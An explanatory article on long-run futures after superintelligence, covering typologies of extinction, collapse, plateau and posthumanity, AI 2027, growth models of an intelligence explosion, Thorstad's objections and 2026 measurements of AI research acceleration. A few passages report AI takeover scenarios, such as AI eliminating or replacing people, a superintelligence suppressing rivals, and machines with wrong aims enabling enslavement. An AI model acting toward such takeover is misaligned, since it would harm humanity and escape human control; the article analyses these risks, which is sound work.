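# Long-run scenarios for humanity after superintelligence: singularity, lasting utopia, catastrophe and the transition bottleneck

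## What kinds of long-run future do writers describe?

The study of humanity's long-run future is a small field that draws on philosophy, economics and the natural sciences. Its writers ask how the basic conditions of human life may change over centuries, millennia or longer, including whether humans will die out, settle other planets or be surpassed in intelligence by machines. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that every major religion has addressed the subject, as did Hegel, Kant and Marx, but that people have seldom treated it as one on which they could be right or wrong. The idea that this future might depend on a sudden burst of technological progress dates from the middle of the twentieth century. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential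 singularity". The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of a machine clever enough to design better machines, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

Writers often use four terms. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition depends on the AI's effects, a merely competent system could qualify if it were cheap and used everywhere. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work, including strategy, science and invention. A singularity is a period of extremely fast technological growth that abruptly changes the human condition. Bostrom uses the word only to mean this abruptness, while some growth models use it in the mathematical sense, with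 output growing without limit in finite time. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The most important condition in that last definition is permanence. A pandemic that killed 95% of people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if some groups survived in quarantine and their descendants rebuilt. Bostrom's own wording refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humans, so one could argue that a world in which thriving machines had replaced people would not be a catastrophe.

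### Two ways of sorting the futures

Bostrom sorts futures by the level of technology that civilisation reaches and holds. He plots technological development against time, with a band across the middle of the graph for the "human condition". In extinction, the line falls to nothing because humanity dies out within something like 100,000 years and leaves no meaningful successor; turning into another species does not count. In recurrent collapse, the line rises and falls within the band indefinitely as civilisation repeatedly breaks down and recovers. In a plateau, it flattens out near today's level or somewhat higher. In posthumanity, it rises above the band.

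Bostrom loosely defines the top of the band, the posthuman condition, as having at least one of these features: more than a trillion people; a life expectancy above 500 years; a large share of the population with minds more than two standard deviations beyond the current human maximum; near-complete control, for most people, over what they perceive; psychological suffering that has become rare; or some other change as deep as any of these. He concedes that the list is vague and arbitrary. The definition does not require altered bodies or a particular speed of change, and a singularity is a rapid rise to the same condition.

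Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), proposed a second scheme, with four types of trajectory. They define a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the whole time it could continue to exist, and they count as "human" any civilisation that traces back to the present population, even one run by robots. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly recognisable into the distant future. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it. In a technological transformation trajectory, breakthroughs in AI, biotechnology or atom-by-atom manufacturing put it on a fundamentally different course. In an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond Earth into the reachable cosmos.

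| Bostrom | Baum and colleagues | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Catastrophe | Extinction is one kind of catastrophe trajectory; in others, people survive without industry, or without farming either |
| Recurrent collapse | Catastrophe, with repeated recovery | Close, though recovery is uncertain in the second scheme |
| Plateau | Status quo | Close for a plateau near today's level; a low plateau after a collapse is a catastrophe trajectory |
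| Posthumanity | Technological transformation or astronomical | Broad overlap; small space colonies alone would not make a civilisation posthuman |

A future can also move from one row to another. A breakthrough in AI might lead to extinction or to space colonization, and survivors of a catastrophe might rebuild and later transform themselves.

The two schemes rest on different judgements about recovery. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from. Baum and colleagues are much less sure. They expect survivors to keep farming or regain it, although a population that missed its early chance might have to wait for a suitable warm period between ice ages, which comes only every 100,000 years or so. They are more worried about industry, which arose only once, in Britain. The Chinese, Greeks, Indians and Romans never developed it, despite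 their learning and large trading networks. Survivors would lack the most accessible coal, oil and ores, but would still have water power and refined metal from ruined cities. Baum and colleagues tentatively estimate that a farming society that had lost industry would have a roughly even chance of regaining it. Never regaining it would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition, even though it seems mild compared with extinction. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a single industrial revolution is thin evidence for either view.

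Neither scheme ranks futures by how good they are. The vertical axis in Bostrom's diagrams shows only the level of technology. Baum and colleagues leave theirs unlabelled, partly because ethical theories disagree about whether to measure total welfare, average welfare or the condition of the worst off. They also allow for trajectories below zero. Powerful technology controlled by a few people, or by machines with the wrong aims, could support mass enslavement, and the curve would then look like that of a flourishing civilisation turned upside down. A lasting utopia and a lasting tyranny with the same technology therefore fall into the same class.

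### What survives a long stretch of time

Bostrom expects recurrent collapse and plateaus to become less likely the further ahead one looks, partly because of what he calls the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if research and development do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If this is true, a government that cut funding for one line of research would only delay the capability it leads to. Either another route would lead to the same capability, or general progress in instruments and understanding would make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort would be enough.

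The conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might never build something they could have built. The conjecture also covers only which capabilities people will have, not how they will use them. Bostrom allows that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and customs, and chance.

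Radically longer lives and machine intelligence appear to be physically possible, so a civilisation that continues research should eventually move beyond the human condition. Anyone who predicts a plateau therefore has to explain why research would stop. Bostrom finds the usual explanations weak. Technical difficulty would have to be a barrier of complexity that trial and error cannot overcome, since a long series of feasible steps only takes time, and it would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. A decision to stop would have to bind every country and underground group, hold for tens of thousands of years, and work by means that did not themselves transform human life.

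The argument against recurrent collapse is that even a small chance of ending the pattern in each cycle adds up over many cycles. If each cycle of collapse and recovery has a 2% chance of ending the pattern, whether through extinction or through escape to a higher level, the chance that it continues after *n* cycles is 0.98ⁿ, or about 13% after 100 cycles and 1 in 24,000 after 500. If a cycle took 100,000 years, 500 cycles would take 50 million years. Baum and colleagues expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable much later, in a few hundred million to a few billion years.

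Bostrom states that the pattern is certain to end unless the chance of a breakout, here 2% per cycle, shrinks towards zero fast enough. If it halved with every cycle, from 2% to 1% to 0.5% and so on, the chances would add up to only 4%, and the pattern would have about a 96% chance of going on for ever. Such a decline is imaginable. Baum and colleagues suspect that successive civilisations would tend to be smaller, mainly because their predecessors had burned the fossil fuels, and a smaller civilisation may be less able to break out upwards. But it would probably also be easier to wipe out, and extinction would end the cycle too.

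The same arithmetic makes a lasting plateau less likely, because every century brings some chance of leaving it. Bostrom makes an exception for a plateau enforced by a very stable political system. Such a regime, with far greater powers of surveillance and population control than any government has had, might choose to preserve the status quo and might manage to hold civilisation completely still. This would be lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. The exception is in tension with his earlier argument, since he also suspects that surveillance or mind control strong enough to halt technology everywhere might change life so much that the result would count as posthuman. Whatever one calls the outcome, the possibility that advanced tools could make a halt permanent is a gap in the case against plateaus.

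Baum and colleagues reach a similar view of the status quo, but their evidence is Earth's major extinctions, the upheavals that farming and industry brought, and the present speed of change. They grant that they may be underestimating how durable the status quo is. Neither argument includes a date, so "eventually" could mean fifty years or fifty million.

### Whether anyone can know

In a 2001 paper on nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued roughly that nobody can predict the long-run future and nobody should try. They called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future and held that a society needs knowledge, the capacity to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and institutions that can adapt. Bostrom answers that each of these involves prediction, because experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and nobody can pick out a resilient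 institution without some idea of what it will have to withstand. He still regards flexible plans as one part of a sensible response.

He adds that predictability is a matter of degree and does not always decrease further into the future. For example, we may not know where a traveller will be one hour into her journey but still know that she will have arrived after five. Ruling out even one scenario, or showing that one set of probabilities is less reasonable than another, gives us some knowledge of the future.

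The traveller example is persuasive because she has a destination. Humanity has no set destination, so the comparison works only where some states are hard to leave once entered. Extinction is plainly one. Physics implies others on the longest timescales. Baum and colleagues, for example, cite an estimate that all stars will have stopped shining in about 10¹⁴ years. There is no comparable fixed point for the first centuries after superintelligence, where most of the disagreement lies. Bostrom's reply defeats the claim that any prediction is as good as any other, but it helps little with making a forecast.

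### Four ways of modelling the future

A typology like the two above takes less work to build than any other kind of model. It covers the whole range of outcomes and can show that a particular future, such as a permanent plateau, needs a special explanation. But it includes no mechanism or dates, and having four categories is no reason to give each a 25% probability.

Narrative scenarios cover fewer possibilities than typologies but describe them in more detail. In the book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagined twelve worlds that might follow the development of AI. Conn, in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), summarises each in a sentence or two. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence interferes with human affairs just enough to prevent the creation of a rival, and technological progress stalls for good. In "1984", a human surveillance state bans the research, and in "Reversion",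 society returns to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish. All three are plateaus. The first two look like Bostrom's exception, enforced by a machine in "Gatekeeper" and by a government in "1984". "Reversion" has no obvious enforcer and would be harder to sustain. In other scenarios, AI eliminates people ("Conquerors"), replaces them with their blessing ("Descendants"), keeps a few of them in something like a zoo, or shares the world with them under a system of property rights. The scenarios vary in who is in control and how people fare, which the typologies leave out. They are illustrations, and the list gives no reason to think one more probable than another.

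*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a narrative that aims at accuracy. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up the company's research until, during 2027, they surpass all humans at all tasks. The team wrote one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing one ending, a race between the United States and China, they wrote a second, more hopeful branch in which developers slow down. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the race ending as human extinction and the hopeful one as an irreversible concentration of power.

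Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true as told. A story with ten independent turns, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance. The AI 2027 team call their scenario one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they explained that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

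A concrete story can be checked against events. The AI Futures Project reviewed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the story. The best score on a well-known test of software engineering was 74.5% by the middle of the year, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. A good record on revenue and test scores lends some support to the early chapters but very little to the endings, which depend on what superintelligent systems would want and how governments would react. The team had warned that its uncertainty grows sharply after 2026, when AI begins to accelerate AI research and straight trend lines are no longer a reliable guide.

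Planners use the same form without claiming to forecast. The AI Futures Project's next story, *AI 2040*, is "a recommendation, not a prediction", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) rates several futures on six scales, including capability, job displacement, security and international cooperation. A policy that works in all of them is attractive even if nobody knows which will occur, provided that the future that does occur is among them.

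Growth models use equations instead of stories. The simplest extend a past trend. Bostrom calculated that at the growth rate of the previous half century, the world economy would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost 50 times larger by 2100. The forecast depends heavily on which trend is chosen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from computing and similar fields, where performance doubles every couple of years, and predicted a singularity around 2045. World output, which includes slow industries as well as fast ones, has doubled only about every 20 years. More elaborate models include feedback, in which smarter machines speed up the making of still smarter ones. Growth models are useful because they show what an assumption implies. Baum and colleagues show, for instance, that a civilisation spreading through space at a fixed maximum speed *v*, and already making full use of every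 region it holds, occupies at most a sphere of volume (4/3)π(*vt*)³ after time *t*. It can therefore grow no faster than the cube of time, so any exponential trend must eventually break. But an equation for output doesn't show who owns the output or whether anyone survives to benefit from it.

Models of risk per century describe little besides whether humanity survives. If the chance of existential catastrophe is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the expected wait for the catastrophe is 1/*r* centuries. This formula makes estimates stated in different forms comparable. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30%, or about 7% per century. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century alone. If the odds were even in each of five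 centuries, the chance of surviving all five would be about 3%, compared with Leslie's 70%. Both estimates are personal judgements, however, and converting them does not make them more reliable. Bostrom, who reports both figures, warns of a publication bias, since people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

If the risk stayed constant at Leslie's rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 1,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. A long future is likely only if the risk falls a great deal. Bostrom mentions the view that the next few centuries are a critical phase, after which civilisation's life expectancy could be very long. A transition bottleneck is a limited period of high existential risk around the arrival of superintelligence, followed by much lower risk for those who get through. Writers usually call this a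 "time of perils". The image resembles a population bottleneck in biology. Baum and colleagues cite genetic studies suggesting that the human population once shrank to as few as 1,000 to 3,000 people.

Economists use "bottleneck" differently, to mean a task that is necessary for production and slow to improve, so that it limits the gain from improving everything else. The AI Futures Project has this sense in mind when it reports that technical staff at the AI company Anthropic gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in their coding, and infers that AI research as a whole sped up by much less. Writing code faster doesn't remove the wait for computing power to run experiments.

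Severe weak links would delay superintelligence, or make the dangerous transition take decades when it might otherwise have taken months. A slower transition could be safer, because people would have time to correct mistakes, or more dangerous, because people would be exposed to the danger for longer.

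## Could superintelligence make progress run away?

Growth models with feedback go back to an argument by I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

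Good's argument has a gap, because he didn't specify how large the improvements would be. If the first redesign made the machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, an endless series of redesigns would leave it only about 21% better than when it started. An explosion can happen only if the improvements don't shrink too fast or take too long to find.

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay put less weight on the mechanism, allowing for several routes to superhuman intelligence, including computer networks, direct links between brains and machines, and biological enhancement. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His main point was that nobody living before the event could foresee much of what came after it. Ray Kurzweil was far more willing to predict. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued from the historical record that each generation of technology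 supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

### Three claims under one word

Discussions of the singularity often treat three claims of very different strength as one. The weakest, that AI can help to improve AI, is already true. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) throughout the working day.

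A stronger claim is that progress accelerates, meaning that its growth rate keeps rising. In ordinary exponential growth, the rate is constant. An economy that grows by 3% every year adds more output each year, but its growth rate stays at 3%.

The strongest claim is that growth becomes infinite in finite time. This requires something like hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity that is growing. Acceleration alone is not enough, because if a growth rate rose by one percentage point every year, output would still be finite on every future date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff with first discussing this possibility for self-improving machines, in 1985. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the word "singularity" much more loosely when he said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like,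 in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) rejects that description.

### When feedback runs away

A short equation shows what separates the three claims. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be the amount of research effort that goes into improving it. Economists commonly write the growth rate of *A* as

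*g* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to research effort: doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find: each time the software becomes twice as good, the same effort yields growth that is lower by a factor of 2^β.

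While people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them a company can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good then supplies twice as much research effort, so *R* rises in step with *A*, and the equation becomes

*g* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

Whether progress runs away depends on the sign of λ − β. If it is positive, the growth rate of software rises as the software improves. If it is zero, growth is exponential. If it is negative, the growth rate falls, even though AI keeps improving itself.

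At each point in the second doubling, *A* is twice what it was at the matching point in the first, so growth is 2^(λ − β) times as fast and the doubling takes 2^−(λ − β) times as long. The same ratio applies to every later pair of doublings. With λ − β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, infinitely many doublings take 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months in total. With λ − β = −0.5, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before, and the total time increases without limit.

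| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 40 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 17 months | 23 years | 75 years |

The equation has software becoming infinitely good after 41 months, so it must fail before then. The number of doublings before it fails is what matters, since ten or twenty would be enough to change the world. A positive λ − β also doesn't guarantee a sudden change. At 0.05, the doublings still converge, but they take about 29 years.

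Past growth rates offer a way to estimate whether the feedback would run away. Suppose the number of human researchers has grown at a rate *n* while software has improved at a steady rate *g*. For *g* to hold steady, the gain from extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ*n* = β*g*, or λ/β = *g*/*n*. The feedback would therefore run away if software has been improving faster than research effort has been growing. For example, if software efficiency had tripled every year while research effort doubled, λ/β would be about 1.6.

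Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this comparison and finds that software has probably improved faster than the effort behind it has grown. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even with no additional chips. But the calculation measures effort by the number of human researchers, and computing power for experiments was growing over the same years. If some of the progress came from running more experiments, adding AI researchers without adding chips would not reproduce it. Forethought treats the shortage of computing power for experiments as one of two main obstacles. The other is that training a new model can take months, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling every 16 days. Forethought judges that either obstacle could slow the process but neither is certain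 to prevent it.

### More than one loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the reasoning beyond software to a network of research sectors that AI might improve. In its semi-endogenous growth model, research drives growth but ideas get harder to find, so the number of human researchers must keep growing just to hold growth steady. Two feedback loops work against that tendency. In the technological loop, an advance in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers improve software. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

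Loops that would each fade alone can therefore run away together. Take a case where λ/β is 0.8, so that software feeding on itself would slow down. Suppose that every doubling of software also earns enough money to increase the stock of chips by 0.3 of a doubling. Research effort then rises by 1.3 doublings for each doubling of software, and 1.3 × 0.8 is 1.04, just over the threshold. (These numbers are invented, but they show how little extra help a loop may need when it is close to the line.)

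Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They find that slow tasks elsewhere don't overturn this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Whether it would spread that fast depends on weak links.

This is the best-developed case for runaway growth, but the six-year figure assumes full automation and is not a forecast of when that will happen. The result also requires trends to hold far outside the conditions in which they were measured. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the paper, was more guarded about automating research alone in an earlier review with Trammell. They found that automating production, so that machines could build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth under a wide range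 of assumptions. Automating research would speed up the change but might not bring it about on its own. The two papers are compatible, because Davidson and colleagues' result also requires help from outside the software sector or very strong returns within it.

### How fast could research effort grow?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that progress could be rapid without a singularity. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare the growth of human research effort, about 4% a year, with that of AI research effort, which they estimate by multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model of given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI workers at a given level to grow 25-fold a year. That is an annual rise of 2,400%, about 600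 times the human rate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the ratio at more than 500.

At first this makes little difference, because AI contributes a small share of the total effort. Once AI effort equals human effort, the total grows much faster. If each counts as one unit at that point, the total a year later is about 26 units, whereas human effort alone would have grown by only 4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard 25-fold as conservative because they leave out improvements in how developers use a model after its main training, which might raise the figure to 75-fold, and assume that companies use every gain to run more AI workers rather than cleverer ones.

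They conclude that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The equation above gives a rough check. Growth of 4% a year for a century multiplies research effort by 50. If λ is 1, making the same progress ten times faster requires effort to grow 50-fold to keep up with harder ideas and another tenfold to go faster, or 500-fold in all. If λ is only 0.5, effort must grow 5,000-fold. Growing 25-fold a year, AI effort would pass 500-fold in about two years and 5,000-fold in less than three. Diminishing returns to research effort are therefore a weak objection to the conclusion, provided that the growth continues and that thinking is what limits research.

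Either condition could fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect the largest training runs to meet power limits after roughly another 10,000-fold increase. They project that effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) will grow about fivefold a year over the next decade, down from tenfold or more so far. They also expect much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments take time. Another weakness in the calculation is that the tenfold fall in cost applies to a fixed level of ability. Running last year's model cheaply adds little to research effort if the remaining problems need this year's model, which may cost more to run.

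Genewein and colleagues, who wrote their report mostly at Google DeepMind, estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They get this figure by multiplying the yearly growth in hardware performance (1.5-fold), investment (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (threefold), then rounding down. Ten more years of this would increase effective compute ten-billion-fold, but they don't assume that capability would rise in proportion. If each new step in capability needs ten times the compute of the last, progress is linear, at one step a year. If capability rises in proportion to compute, progress is exponential. Recursive self-improvement could make it faster than either. They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet show which of these will happen.

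Their more secure prediction is that the abilities AI already has will keep getting cheaper. Even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Existing abilities could therefore spread enormously without the most advanced AI improving any faster, so a boom of that kind would be poor evidence of a singularity.

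Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. In finite systems, friction usually slows growth into an S-curve long before the singularity. Multiplying the growth rate in the feedback equation by (1 − *A*/*K*) models this slowdown, where *K* is a ceiling on how good software can get. With λ − β = 0.5, the growth rate then rises until *A* reaches a third of *K* and falls afterwards. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost identical to hyperbolic growth, so it is impossible to tell from early data where the ceiling is.

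### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest sceptical case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving machines would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind. He thinks this claim needs very strong evidence because sustained acceleration is rare, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

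Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed in 2020 that doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects slow steps in research to hold back the rest, and physical limits on energy and materials to eventually constrain progress. His most distinctive argument is that intelligence may grow more slowly than its inputs. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. If the same is true of intelligence in general, even very rapid growth in inputs would raise it only modestly.

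Thorstad then examines the positive arguments, including one David Chalmers made in 2010. Chalmers started from the premise that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In the terms used above, this comes close to assuming that λ − β is not negative. Thorstad objects that writers assume this on very little evidence, which is a fair criticism of Good and of much of what has been written since.

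The argument from harder ideas is much weaker than it looks, however, because the equation already includes difficulty, as β, and what matters is its size relative to λ. Chip density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, or roughly 35% a year, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about 7% a year. The ratio λ/β is therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If chips had been able to do their own research in those decades, chip progress would have accelerated, even though ideas were becoming much harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures give a ratio of only about a third, well below the threshold. Harder ideas may well prevent runaway growth in the whole economy but not in one fast-moving field, which is why the links between sectors in Davidson and colleagues' model matter so much.

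The argument about linear gains depends on the scale of measurement. Chess ratings are built so that every 400 points of lead multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, which makes a linear rise in rating an exponential rise in odds. Intelligence has no natural unit, so a sceptic could say that a series of machines is improving linearly while a believer says the same series is improving exponentially. The feedback condition avoids this problem because it refers to research output, not intelligence. Thorstad's examples are still a reason not to assume that a thousandfold rise in compute means a thousandfold rise in discoveries.

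Everyone in the debate accepts that physical limits rule out infinite growth. Those limits would rule out an intelligence explosion only if they capped intelligence near human level, and nobody has given a convincing reason to expect that. The most serious objection is that some steps in research are slow, and unlike the other objections, it gets stronger as AI gets faster at everything else.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

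Until recently the argument had to rely on analogies with chips and crops, but several organisations now measure how much AI contributes to AI research.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's method, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those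 times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Tasks with checkable answers are also the easiest for AI companies to train models on. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warns that the same may not be true of other work. METR's results support this warning. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

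Figures from inside companies are also less impressive than METR's time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

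In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time and finds that extrapolations from METR's tests exceed the length observed inside OpenAI by a factor of 33, and inside Google by a factor of 41. Part of the gap may come from selection, since researchers tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, which holds the success rate down. But a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss on that ground. METR's 27-hour horizon is a score on a particular test and does not show that an AI can replace a researcher for three working days.

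Counting the code that researchers produce does not settle how much AI speeds up research. Thomas Kwa, who has tried to infer the speed-up at Anthropic from its code output, points out that if half of a researcher's time goes on other work, and every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even free and instant code could only double the amount written. A larger rise means either that the proportions are flexible or that people are producing code they would once have thought not worth the trouble. Others at METR dispute his assumptions. OpenAI also expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, and reports that people still set its research priorities.

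The most relevant evidence on the overall pace comes from METR, some of whose staff spent a few months on an investigation with access to internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that, apart from one jump, someone could argue that the pace of public models had not changed, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. He also reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The redactions weaken the case, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration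 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Forecasters still reacted strongly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development, all of them now expect that 2027 will bring an AI researcher so capable that a company would rather lose its entire human research staff than do without it. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. That is a good reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also a reason to doubt the precision of their model, which they still use, with its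 results filtered to match METR's figure.

None of these measurements shows the sign of λ − β. Handing work from people to AI raises a company's research effort, which speeds up its progress whether or not the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Suppose that λ is 1 and that automation doubles research effort within a year. Growth doubles with it. If λ − β is negative, growth will later fall back as ideas get harder to find, but the first year's figures would look the same as at the start of a runaway. The two cases become clearly distinguishable only when companies have little work left to hand over and the only source of further acceleration is AI's own improvement.

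## Could slow parts of the economy hold progress back?

Even if AI research began to speed itself up, much of what people produce would still depend on work that better software does not speed up. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet never changed that rate for long. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. This is partly because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

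Decision-making is a weak link. In an interview with Stanford's business school, introduced by McDowell (2026), Jones compares production to a chain of 20 links. If engineers make 17 of them infinitely strong, the other three still determine how much the chain can carry. He also suggests that growth may have held steady at 2% because each great invention arrived as the possibilities of the previous one ran out. If so, AI could be remarkable and still only keep growth at its current rate.

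### How weak links limit output

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this idea into a model of the whole economy. Output requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames in bicycles. Between 0 and 1, some substitution is possible but every task remains essential. At 1 or above, infinite productivity at just one task would make total output infinite.

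The mathematics is simplest when σ is one half. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be each task's share of total costs today, and let *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on be the amount of each task done, relative to today. Total output *Y*, also relative to today, then follows from

1/*Y* = *s*₁/*Y*₁ + *s*₂/*Y*₂ + …

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of costs. The terms for those tasks fall to zero and the remaining terms add up to 1 − *s*, so when σ = 1/2, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. For other values of σ below 1, the multiplier is (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

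| Share of costs that machines take over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.5, if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |

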